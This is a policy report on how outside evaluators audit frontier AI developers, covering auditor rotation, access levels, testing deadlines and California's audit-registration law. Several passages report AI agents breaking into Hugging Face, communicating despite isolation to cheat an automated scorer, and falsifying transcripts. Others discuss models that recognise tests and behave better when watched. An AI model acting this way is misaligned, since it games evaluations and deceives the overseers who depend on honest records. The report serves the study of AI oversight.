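- A country may allow 20 years if the client puts the work out to public tender after ten, or 24 if it appoints more than one firm to audit it jointly.
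- The key partners must leave after seven years and stay away for three.
- Other senior staff must rotate gradually, a few at a time, so that the whole team doesn't leave at once.
- The outgoing firm must give its successor access to its detailed reports from previous years and to information it sent to regulators.

According to guidance from CEAOB, the EU's committee of audit overseers, if an audit firm returns to a client after less than four years, its earlier years still count toward the rotation limit.

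The ten-year limit is much weaker if a country allows the extensions, because a firm that wins a tender could then stay for 20 years. Applying the same limit to the embedded AI evaluators that Amodei proposed in September 2026 would not force anyone out until 2036.

### Evidence from American audits

The largest study of the American rule, Gipper, Hail and Leuz's *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (2017), found little benefit from a new partner. It used the oversight board's confidential data on 3,333 clients of six large audit firms from 2008 to 2014. The data covered more than 17,900 client-years (one client for one year) and 3,852 changes of lead partner, 62% of them due to the five-year limit.

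They looked at many signs of a poor audit, including corrections to published accounts, unusual accounting entries and faults found by inspectors. On average, audits didn't get worse as a partner's term went on, and there was little sign that they improved when a new partner took over. The sample was large enough to reveal quite small changes, such as a shift in the accounting entries of less than 0.1% of a client's assets per year.

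The five-year limit may still be useful. Every partner in the study was subject to it, and Gipper and colleagues suggest that five years may be short enough to prevent a decline. A partner who stayed for 20 years might do much worse, but the data contained no such partners.

One contrary result is that companies announced more corrections to their accounts in the two years after a change of partner. New partners may have been finding their predecessors' mistakes, which is the purpose of rotation. Another American study, by Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans, found the same pattern, which other researchers have interpreted as a sign of better auditing.

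Audit firms also worked to make the handover smooth. New partners spent more hours on the audit in their first year, and at large clients they often shadowed the outgoing partner beforehand. Very short deadlines leave AI evaluators little time for this kind of learning. SecureBio had four days to test Astra, so a newcomer in its place couldn't have taken an extra month to learn.

Changing the whole audit firm was more disruptive. In the first year after 431 such changes, the new firm charged less and worked more hours, but inspectors were more likely to find fault with its audit. The new firm was also more likely to report a serious weakness in the client's financial controls. The new auditors may have noticed more problems and also made more mistakes. Mandatory changes might go better, because no rule required these companies to switch, and a company that changes its auditor may already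 be in trouble.

Another American study found no improvement in the first year or two after a new partner took over, and some evidence of a decline. Robert Whited, one of its authors, told CPA Practice Advisor (2020) that the result also had implications for firm rotation, since people defend both kinds of rotation by arguing that they bring a fresh perspective.

### Evidence from Italy

Italy is a good place to compare audit firm rotation with partner rotation because it requires both. Since 1975, companies have had to change audit firms after at most nine years. Partners have also had to rotate since 2006, at first after six years. *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule* (Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio, 2020) studied 227 listed companies from 2006 to 2012, a sample of 1,100 client-years. The sample included 150 compulsory changes of partner, and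 in 76 of them the firm changed as well.

Nobody can observe audit quality directly, so the researchers looked for accounts that seemed odd. One of their measures uses working capital, which is roughly what a company has tied up in stock and customers' unpaid bills, minus what it owes in the short term. It compares the actual figure with what sales would predict:

gap = | working capital this year − working capital last year × (sales this year ÷ sales last year) |

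If a company had €10 million of working capital last year and its sales grew by 20%, the formula predicts €12 million. If it reports €15 million, the gap is €3 million. The gap may mean that managers adjusted the accounts, which a good auditor should have prevented. But an honest company can also have a large gap, for example if it stocked up before a product launch, so the measure is useful only across many companies.

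A new firm always brings a new partner, so the researchers estimated the effect of any change of partner and the additional effect of also changing the firm. Their three measures of unusual accounts were 26% to 36% lower in years with a new partner. Also changing the firm brought no further improvement.

Share prices followed reported profits more closely in years with a new partner, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more, but less closely after a change of firm. When the researchers compared only the year of the change with the year before, they still found the result for accounts but not the one for investors.

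### Where the studies conflict

The American study found almost no benefit from a new partner, whereas the Italian study found a large one. Horton and colleagues suggest this may be because an American partner hands the client to a colleague, who may not want to expose the firm's mistakes, while an Italian partner knows that a rival firm will eventually examine the files. If that threat makes partners more careful, firm rotation could be useful even though changing the firm adds nothing in the year it happens. The researchers couldn't test this, because Italy has never had partner rotation without firm rotation.

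The explanation is plausible but unproven. The Italian sample is much smaller, and American auditors also face strict inspections and a serious risk of lawsuits, which may leave less for rotation to improve. Other results are mixed. In work that Horton and colleagues review, partner rotation improved audits in China but not in Taiwan. South Korean audits improved after the country required companies to change audit firms, while earlier Italian research found that audit firms were less cautious in their first three years with a client than in the next six.

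There is little evidence yet on the EU's own limit. In *The effect of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation on Audit Quality*, a master's thesis on EU companies from 2014 to 2018, Stix found no improvement in audit quality in the first year after a compulsory change of firm. But a new firm knows least about the company in its first year. Such comparisons can also miss deterrence. If every auditor is always more careful because they expect a successor, the year of the change won't stand out.

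The case for rotating the person in charge is mixed, and the case for rotating the whole organisation is weaker. Rotation also can't make up for bad incentives. Gujarat barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, but its auditors still filed false reports.

### What rotation would cost in AI

An embedded evaluator's staff need equipment, accounts and security clearance from the developer, and then they have to learn how the developer trains and monitors its models. If this setup takes eight weeks, it uses about 15% of a one-year term or 5% of a three-year term. An incoming team could overlap with the outgoing one, as American audit partners do, so that proper scrutiny continued during the setup, but somebody would have to pay both teams for those weeks.

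A three-year term seems a reasonable compromise for an organisation that works inside a developer. The evaluator spends little of the term on set-up and has at most two years of future fees at stake. One-year terms would remove more of the financial pressure but triple the time lost to set-up.

The supply of evaluators is a harder problem. If an evaluator can't return for two terms after it leaves, each developer needs at least three qualified evaluators for each risk area, such as biology or hacking. The first would serve from 2027 to 2029, the second from 2030 to 2032 and the third from 2033 to 2035, after which the first could return. If one of them closed or went into business with the developer, the developer would need a fourth to avoid a term with no eligible evaluator.

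With only three evaluators, everyone would also know who came next. That would stop a developer from shopping around for a lenient successor. But the evaluators might quietly agree not to embarrass one another, and then none of them would have to worry about being exposed by the next.

Three evaluators could serve all six companies that signed the White House accord if each worked at two of them at once. That would be difficult at their present size. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that Apollo had 15 to 20 staff and METR between 21 and 50, and that the whole field had a few hundred full-time employees. Apollo's team of six at OpenAI would be around a third of its staff, and a second team of the same size would leave three to eight people for its other work.

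A shortage of evaluators could even let developers avoid external testing. According to Brundage and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to have independent external evaluations only if they can find qualified evaluators. If a rotation rule disqualified the only group with the right skills, a developer could truthfully say that it had found nobody.

### Rotation or several evaluators at once

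Koivula and Tlaie propose that an assessor who works with a single AI company should have to rotate after a set period, as auditors of companies listed in the UK do. They accept that long partnerships are efficient but worry that such partnerships make assessors dependent.

The AI Evaluator Forum's September letter instead asks developers to embed several organisations at once, and none of its five conditions calls for rotation. A term limit would also fit poorly in AEF-1, because AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time.

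Having several evaluators at once is better than rotation in some ways. If two groups test the same model in the same month and disagree, readers find out immediately. Under rotation, a missed flaw might not be exposed for three years, and by then the new evaluator would be testing a different model. Using several evaluators also avoids losing the knowledge of one who has to leave. The European Union evidently regards joint auditors as a partial substitute for rotation, since it lets countries extend the limit on an auditor's tenure to 24 years for companies that use them.

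But each of these evaluators still hopes to be invited back, and the developer can drop the harshest and keep the others. To check each other's work as a successor would, they would also need to examine the same things. OpenAI's four assessors cover more ground than one would, but they have different jobs, so if Apollo missed a sign that a model was secretly working against its developer, Transluce might never come across it.

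### Rotating red-teamers around a continuing auditor

A developer could keep one auditor for several years and bring in a different red team for each major model. Brundage and colleagues propose part of this structure. A lead auditor would take responsibility for the whole audit and coordinate specialist subcontractors. The lead auditor would review slow-changing matters such as governance and safety culture once or twice a year, while a new model or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. This structure would suit rotation well, though they don't present it that way.

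Auditors and red-teamers need different kinds of knowledge. An auditor has to know how a company makes decisions and whether it kept last year's promises, which takes time to learn. A red-teamer trying to extract instructions for a weapon needs skill and new ideas far more than knowledge of the company's internal history. Companies already hire outside hackers in this way to test their computer networks, often repeatedly.

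The arrangement would therefore keep most of the benefits of rotating red teams. A new team would bring new attacks, find it easier to report flaws that its predecessor missed, and have less future work to lose. The auditor could arrange accounts and explain the systems, so the team would need less set-up. The auditor should withhold the list of earlier attacks until the new team has tried its own, because the team may otherwise repeat them.

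The continuing auditor would still be familiar with the developer and dependent on it. If the auditor also chose the red teams, it could pick gentle ones, and if it wrote the only report, it could play down what they found. An outside body should choose the red teams, and each team should write its own report. The auditor could change its lead person every five years, after a period of shadowing, and the American evidence suggests this wouldn't cause much disruption. But the new lead would work for the same organisation and need to keep the same client, so the auditor would still need either a long contract that the developer couldn't cancel or an outside body to assign it to the developer.

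## What evaluators are allowed to see and what they can verify

An evaluator can check only what the developer lets it see, no matter who chooses and pays the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments still rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. Evaluators with a contract may get much more, such as an early copy of a model or a desk in the developer's offices.

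### Six kinds of access

Anyone with an account can test the public product. If a developer claims that its chatbot refuses to write phishing emails, an outsider can ask for 1,000 of them in different ways and count the refusals. The count doesn't show how convincing the emails would be if the model stopped refusing, and it comes too late to influence the release.

From 2 to 9 April 2026, SecureBio had access to two checkpoints (saved copies of a model from before its release) of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so it could test the model's knowledge of biology while OpenAI still had time to respond. The model scored higher than all the human experts on SecureBio's knowledge tests. But developers can keep training a model after handing over a checkpoint, so these tests can't confirm that the released model will behave the same way.

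A version without safeguards lets an evaluator check a claim that the model couldn't give dangerous help even if someone bypassed them. These safeguards include safety training and filters, which are separate software that blocks dangerous questions or answers. OpenAI switched off its biological filters for the GPT-5.5 evaluation, and SecureBio also asks developers for versions without the safety training. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers both the version OpenAI planned to launch and a "railfree" one without safeguards. The railfree version beat every model SecureBio had previously tested on one set of practical tasks. Such a result doesn't show how hard the safeguards are to bypass.

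Reasoning text and logs help an evaluator find out why a model did something. An evaluator with the raw chain of thought and a record of each action can check a claim that a model never discussed cheating in a particular set of runs. But the evaluator can't be sure that the model wrote down everything that influenced it, or that the record is accurate. When METR investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, it found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. In October 2026 METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical security infrastructure.

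Internal documents and interviews show whether a developer's public statements match what it believes. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had greatly sped up its research but had not doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version, which METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below a factor of two, and the company said the overall figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was accurate, but it would have given readers a different impression from METR's. Even with internal documents, an evaluator cannot confirm that the developer's beliefs are correct or that it has handed over everything relevant.

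An embedded evaluator can watch decisions as the developer makes them. If a developer has promised to pause training whenever its monitoring system raises a serious alarm, an embedded evaluator could see what happens on the day of an alarm, whereas an outside reviewer might read about it months later. But even an embedded evaluator can't check claims that depend on information the developer withholds. At Anthropic, METR can't see customer data, so it can't read customers' conversations to confirm what Anthropic reports about misuse.

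Evaluators don't always get these kinds of access in order. METR has read confidential documents for reviews in which it ran few or no tests, while a red team may have an unprotected model and no documents. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the raw chain of thought, so METR could study models that staff were already using inside the companies. Tests of a launch version can't cover this period of internal use, and METR has argued since January 2025 that models can be dangerous before their public release.

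### AI Assurance Levels

Even a careful audit may depend on documents that the company selected. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At a higher level, the auditor has examined more of the company and taken less on trust. The levels rate confidence in the audit's conclusions rather than safety, so an auditor could conclude at AAL-4, with great confidence, that a model was dangerous.

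| Level | What the auditor examines | Access | What readers must still assume | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, over a limited period | Some non-public information, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The company's information is accurate and nothing important is missing | The peak of current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
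| AAL-2 | The system and the risks of the company as a whole | More non-public information, and less reliance on the company's statements | The company isn't hiding anything important that the auditor had no way to check | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Deep enough that the auditor takes little for granted | The company isn't carrying out a serious deception | Not yet feasible |
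| AAL-4 | The same range, continuously | Deep enough to rule out serious deception | The auditor is competent and has understood what it saw | Not yet feasible |

The upper levels' wider scope matters because model tests can miss risks that come from the company. A model might pass every test even though its developer stores it on a badly protected server, where a thief could copy it and remove its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. To assess these risks, auditors may need to see how a company trains its models and divides up its computing power, and what its leaders decided.

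Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want each audit to state the conditions on which its conclusions depend. If an auditor approved a model on condition that it had no internet access, the approval would lapse when the developer connected it. An AAL-1 audit covers a limited period and can miss such a change, but continuous monitoring at AAL-4 should catch it.

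AAL-4 is out of reach because it requires an auditor to rule out deception. The auditor would have to confirm that the company wasn't training another model on undeclared computers, that the model tested was the one customers used, and that nobody had edited the logs. Interviews and document requests can't establish any of this if the company is determined to deceive the auditor.

The paper came out nine months before METR began its embedded work at Anthropic. METR's access there looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, because METR can inspect internal systems instead of waiting for written answers. Whether its audits reach AAL-2 will also depend on their scope, since a team that had complete access but studied only one risk wouldn't have assessed the company as a whole.

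### Time to test

Even with full access to a model, an evaluator can verify very little in an afternoon. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the testing periods that developers and evaluators had disclosed. The last row adds SecureBio's evaluation of OpenAI's Astra model, which NPR reported.

| Model | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | Most of the work in one week |
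| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week each |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | Eight days |
| Astra (2026) | SecureBio | Four business days, spread over six calendar days |

SecureBio had agreed to five business days for Astra but got four, and AEF-1 describes 20 as often necessary. NPR didn't report which tests SecureBio dropped when it narrowed its scope. Which tests it dropped matters more than the lost day, because the most important result could be missing if SecureBio left out the test of whether safeguards hold, while leaving out a repeat of a routine knowledge test would do little harm. SecureBio's own rules require it to tell readers when its access was insufficient and how this probably affected its judgment of risk. A list of the dropped tests would also be useful.

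Only part of the 10 to 14 days' notice that Dave Kasten of Palisade Research described is available for testing. Fourteen calendar days contain ten working days, and ten calendar days contain six to eight. In that time, the evaluator also has to set up its software, analyse the results and discuss a draft with the developer. Even if it tested the model on every working day, it would have at most ten days of testing, half of the 20 days.

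Short deadlines are especially harmful to tests of AI agents. If one attempt at a long task takes a day, an evaluator with four days can make only four attempts in a row. It could run hundreds of copies at once, but it would still have few chances to learn from failed attempts and improve the instructions it gives the model. A model that fails because of poor instructions looks weaker than it is. Four days also leave little time for developers to fix what evaluators find and for evaluators to test again, a cycle that Patricia Paskov of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on standards for AI evaluation, described to NPR.

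Developers could relieve some of this pressure by sharing checkpoints earlier. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and had preliminary findings by 14 November. An even earlier checkpoint would give evaluators more time but would differ more from the released model. It would be sensible to test an early checkpoint, work out which tests are informative, and repeat those on the final version. SecureBio, for example, could do much more in four days if it had already spent three weeks on an earlier checkpoint.

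### Three ways METR checks developers

METR has tested models, reviewed developers' own evidence and investigated an incident. It had very different access in each job and had to take different things on trust.

#### Testing a model

For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received the final version, a railfree version and the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a guide to the software that lets the model act as an agent, and updated answers to METR's questions about risk. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve what METR published.

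METR began to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task it can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. The result depended heavily on how METR handled the data, so it couldn't support a precise claim about the model's ability. This finding is useful because a developer that published only one number would have hidden the uncertainty.

OpenAI describes outside evaluations of this kind as open-ended and says evaluators use their own methods. METR therefore doesn't have to rely on the developer's scores, but it must trust that the model it received matches the one released.

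#### Reviewing the developer's evidence

METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk with access to the unredacted report and a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team whose job is to challenge the company's safety work. It also received written answers to its questions and interviewed key employees. An internal critique is particularly valuable to a reviewer with limited time, since its writers know the company's systems and may already have found the weakest parts of the argument.

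METR was also one of the outside reviewers of OpenAI's gpt-oss experiment, and it later published its recommendations and OpenAI's response. A reviewer can correct a badly designed experiment if the developer can still change the procedure. Because OpenAI ran the experiment, however, METR could judge the method but not confirm the measurements for itself.

METR's most extensive work of this kind took place at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR interviewed staff and saw data on training and computing power, results for unreleased models, and Anthropic's own index of test scores. The work began before the embedded arrangement and overlapped with its start, but ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)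 quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the two projects were separate.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model had given a figure of 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released, so nobody working from public data could have made the same calculation.

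Access also helped METR discount weak evidence. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal Slack, some employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these estimates very little weight because employees had made them with little thought and because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

The same evidence helped METR assess a formal claim about risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. The more useful part of the review is its view that these models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

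Readers can't easily check any of this because METR could show far less than it verified. METR acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

#### Investigating an incident

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, working under contract for METR, investigate on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. OpenAI planned a two-day visit at the end of July. It invited the investigators back twice in August, first so that it could answer questions about how it had assembled the data and then so that it could supply a fuller set of transcripts, which brought the total to six days. METR took no payment but used about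 $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models.

The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought. Three people working eight hours a day on site would have had less than seven minutes per transcript, even if every transcript had been ready on the first morning, so they relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis.

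METR concluded that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had found a way to communicate, and that around 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how an automated scorer worked so they could cheat it. These findings come from the agents' own messages and reasoning, so they are much stronger than a guess based on the damage.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration between 26 June and 13 July. According to Redwood Research, this excluded questions such as how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended and whether the company's planned remedies were adequate. The investigators also didn't see OpenAI's own report on the incident before publication and hadn't agreed to confirm its claims. Readers can therefore learn a lot from METR's report about what the agents did, but very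 little about whether OpenAI handled the incident well.

An incident shows what models do when nobody has staged the misbehaviour, so it can provide better evidence about their tendencies than a laboratory test. But evaluators investigate it afterwards and depend on the records that survive. METR's investigators got more complete records only because they had pointed out gaps in the first set and OpenAI chose to help.

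### Working inside the developer

Employee-like access should make such gaps easier to find. An evaluator working inside the company may learn from a meeting or an internal message about something an outside reviewer might not think to ask about. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. The team can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

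Embedded evaluators can also follow a model through training. If a model begins to cheat in the third week and the developer changes the training data in the fourth, a test just before release might find nothing wrong. An evaluator who saw both weeks could ask whether the change had removed the tendency or only taught the model to hide it.

Anthropic gives some evaluators more access than others. Reuters reports that the company is developing three tiers. Evaluators in the first carry out narrow investigations, those in the second receive more information, and those in the third have employee-like access. In October 2026 SecureBio was in the first tier and METR in the third. The tiers are Anthropic's own and don't correspond to the AALs, so an evaluator in the third tier hasn't necessarily carried out an AAL-3 audit. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded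 evaluators should see.

OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 are much narrower, although Altman had publicly matched Anthropic's promise. Apollo Research will see unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. This access is far more than most evaluators get. But thezvi points out that the assessors have no access to OpenAI's Slack, can speak only to certain people, and will stay for a limited time. None of the assessors' four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

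Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. Balesni had asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening at all, given Altman's promise. The published terms support this criticism, though a dismissed employee may have a grievance. An assessor that must request each set of records is still working like an outside reviewer, even if it is based in the company's office.

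#### Growing close to the host

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a public authority with legal powers, and the bank can't make them leave, whereas METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it.

Months of shared work can make this dependence harder to resist. The embedded evaluators need busy engineers to explain things, and engineers may be less willing to help someone whose last report embarrassed their team. An evaluator may also come to share the company's assumptions about which risks are normal. Financial auditors face the same familiarity threat, but they don't usually spend every day in one client's offices.

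METR disclosed a related pressure in its report on the Hugging Face break-in. It said its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that it didn't want to discourage developers from inviting investigators after future incidents. These considerations affected its judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though METR stood by its substantive conclusions. The investigators had spent six days at OpenAI, and a team that stayed for a year would have to make many more such calls.

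To protect Anthropic's secrets, METR separates the team embedded there from its other staff, including researchers who work with Anthropic on different projects. This could slightly worsen the problem of the team becoming too trusting, because the colleagues best placed to notice it can't see the team's evidence. METR could give one or two senior people access to that evidence but keep them out of Anthropic's offices, so that somebody without daily ties to the company could question the team's conclusions.

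### Why developers limit access

Developers have good reasons to be careful with an unreleased model, especially when its safeguards are off. If an evaluator's computer is badly isolated, a capable model could reach systems unrelated to the test. In August 2026 OpenAI described incidents during outside cybersecurity evaluations of its models and announced a review of how it handles such tests. The review would cover how OpenAI responds when evaluators ask for internet access or lowered safeguards, and how evaluators isolate the model and protect passwords.

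This is a reason to control where and how evaluators work, but usually not to withhold material from them, because a developer can let them run dangerous tests on its own secure computers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material on site, under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI tools could also summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share, though the auditor would then have to check the tool.

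Trade secrets are more difficult. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture, the design of the network itself, because evaluators may also work for other companies. This concern is realistic even if everyone behaves honestly, since METR has worked with both Anthropic and OpenAI this autumn. However, a person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that information developers regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. For example, an evaluator might need architectural details to judge whether a new design would make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it, which leaves that judgment to the company.

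Companies can have safety reasons for secrecy as well as commercial ones. McCandlish defended Anthropic's heavy redaction of METR's study by arguing that details of what was speeding up Anthropic's research could show others how to speed up their own. This is a much stronger argument against publishing the details than against showing them to evaluators, and Anthropic evidently accepted that distinction, since it let METR see them.

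Release dates are the weakest reason for limiting evaluators' access. Waiting delays revenue from the public and may let a rival launch first, but the developer sets its own schedule and usually knows weeks ahead that a model is coming. It can plan for a month of outside testing, as it does for its own tests.

#### What evaluators do in return

Evaluators try to earn access by showing that they can keep secrets. METR, which published an outline of its measures in February 2026, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within METR. When a developer provides an unreleased model, METR gives the model an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers on that evaluation can see what it writes. They refer to the developer as the "playful-panda lab" even when everyone in the conversation knows which company it is.

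New METR employees practise answering awkward questions from a colleague. METR also warns its staff about less obvious leaks, such as the title of a calendar event on a meeting-room screen or a bet on a public prediction market. Even saying that METR doesn't have access to a model can leak information, because someone could ask about each model in turn and work out which ones it does have access to. Staff keep a log of slips and near-misses, and outside experts test METR's security at least once a year.

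In two notable security incidents in 2026, attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public models, and later searched METR's public-facing systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case. Still, a small nonprofit that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target, which supports Anthropic's decision to have evaluators use Anthropic's hardware.

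Confidentiality also makes it hard for the people who know most about unreleased models to correct misleading claims about them. METR's policy tells staff to base comments about AI companies only on public information and, except in official communications, to avoid sweeping comparisons, such as saying that no company is close to a certain ability.

### What access can't fix

Even with unlimited access, an evaluator learns only about the behaviour its tests bring out. Suppose a model completes 1,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result can't comfortably rule out:

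(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003

At a failure rate of 0.3%, a model that carries out a million similar tasks a day could fail 3,000 times a day. More tests would lower the 0.3% limit, but they wouldn't help with a failure that appears only in a situation nobody thought to test.

In the Hugging Face incident, METR found that agents working together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. A test of one agent on one computer would have missed this. Anka Reuel of Stanford told NPR that each step, from a model to a larger system and then to several agents, adds sources of variation and makes the results less accurate.

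Tests can also overstate an ability. If the questions were in a model's training data, a high score may show only that the model memorized the answers. SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private and compares a model's scores on these with its scores on the rest. It also marks its tests with distinctive strings of text so it can find leaked copies.

A model that recognises tests is harder to evaluate. If it misbehaves in 2% of the tasks it doesn't recognise as tests, never misbehaves in those it does, and recognises nine tests out of ten, the evaluator will measure a rate of 0.2%. Running ten times as many tests would make that estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

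The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote in an open statement, quoted by NPR, that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that this awareness increasingly undermines black-box tests for deception, in which evaluators see only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box access lets evaluators examine the model's internal calculations, which might show that it had recognised a test even if it never wrote this down. Evaluators would still have to interpret those calculations correctly.

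Tests remain informative about some questions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat at a task, they aren't doing so in pursuit of a very long-term goal. But Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, thinks much of the discussion about verifying and auditing is premature. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but their training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. An embedded evaluator could confirm that a developer had run every test as described and still be unable to say whether a model that passed them was safe.

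## Who licenses and checks the evaluators

Much of what an evaluator sees inside a developer stays confidential, so readers of the evaluator's report have to trust that the evaluator was competent and honest. Governments and professional bodies can check this through registration, licensing, accreditation and re-checking, each of which catches a different failure. For example, they might need to check a new firm that offers to red-team any AI model in one afternoon for $5,000.

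A state that registers evaluators would require each firm to give its name, describe its methods and follow some basic rules. Any firm that complied could then do the work. Registration catches firms that hide who they are or openly break a rule, and it gives people somewhere to complain, but it won't stop a firm that is honest about working far too quickly.

Under licensing, the state decides which firms may evaluate models and can later withdraw its permission. Officials could reject a firm because it plans to spend only an afternoon testing a model, or because a developer owns it. But they rely mostly on the written application, so a firm that describes good methods and then uses bad ones might still get a licence.

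In accreditation, a specialist body tests whether the firm is competent. In other fields, accreditation bodies send several laboratories the same sample and compare their results. For AI, the body could plant ten flaws in a model and require the firm to find at least eight. A firm with a 90% chance of finding each flaw would pass about 93% of the time, and one with a 50% chance about 5%. But the firm knows it is being tested and may send its best people.

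In a re-check, someone else repeats a sample of an evaluation firm's finished work, preferably without warning. This can catch a skilled, licensed evaluator that skipped tests or softened a result. Gujarat's regulator could already disqualify dishonest pollution auditors, but false reports were common until a reform that included surprise re-checks.

### California's register

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that together form the first American rules on who may audit AI, according to Mondaq. AB 1405 requires some auditors to register. SB 813 lets the state designate a more select group as independent verification organisations (IVOs), private evaluators with government approval. Neither law requires developers to have an audit.

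California's AB 1405, as enacted (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to run a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. An auditor must list the Californian laws it audits under, any accreditation it holds, the standards it applies and its reasons for thinking its methods are accurate. It must also pay a yearly fee.

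The agency doesn't have to test any of this, and it must state prominently that registration isn't an endorsement. But auditors must print their registration number on their advertising, and a customer could easily mistake the number for an endorsement.

#### Conflicts of interest

AB 1405 sets four main rules on conflicts:

- An auditor can't take on an audit if a financial, business, employment or other tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee for the audit doesn't count as such a tie by itself.
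- It can't audit its own work.
- Nobody may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the audited company while taking part in the audit.
- The auditor can't assign anyone who worked for the company in the previous 12 months and had a material role in whatever the audit covers.

The ban on job talks is stricter than AEF-1, which relies on disclosure. If METR's study of Anthropic had been a covered audit, the evaluator who was discussing a job at Anthropic would have had to end the talks or leave the project. The ban on self-review would stop Goodfire from auditing any system it had materially helped OpenAI build.

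The 12-month bar is fairly narrow. It would stop an engineer who left OpenAI's safety team in March from auditing that team's work in October, but not the following April, and it wouldn't apply to a former OpenAI salesman.

Earlier drafts also barred auditors from joining the audited company for 12 months after an audit. The final law has no such ban, so an auditor could apply for a job with the developer days after signing the report. An auditor who plans to do that has almost as much reason to be lenient as one already in talks about a job. Restoring the ban would help, but it would make it harder for a small evaluator to recruit people who might later want to work for a developer.

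Accenture's sales partnership with Anthropic looks like a business tie that the general rule covers. However, nobody approves an audit in advance, so Accenture would be the first to judge its own independence.

Licensed accountants can instead satisfy the law's conflict rules by following their own profession's standards, and California's accountancy board investigates complaints about them. Accountants have far more experience with conflict rules than AI evaluators do, but a licence to audit company accounts is not evidence that someone can get past a model's safeguards.

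#### Reports, records and complaints

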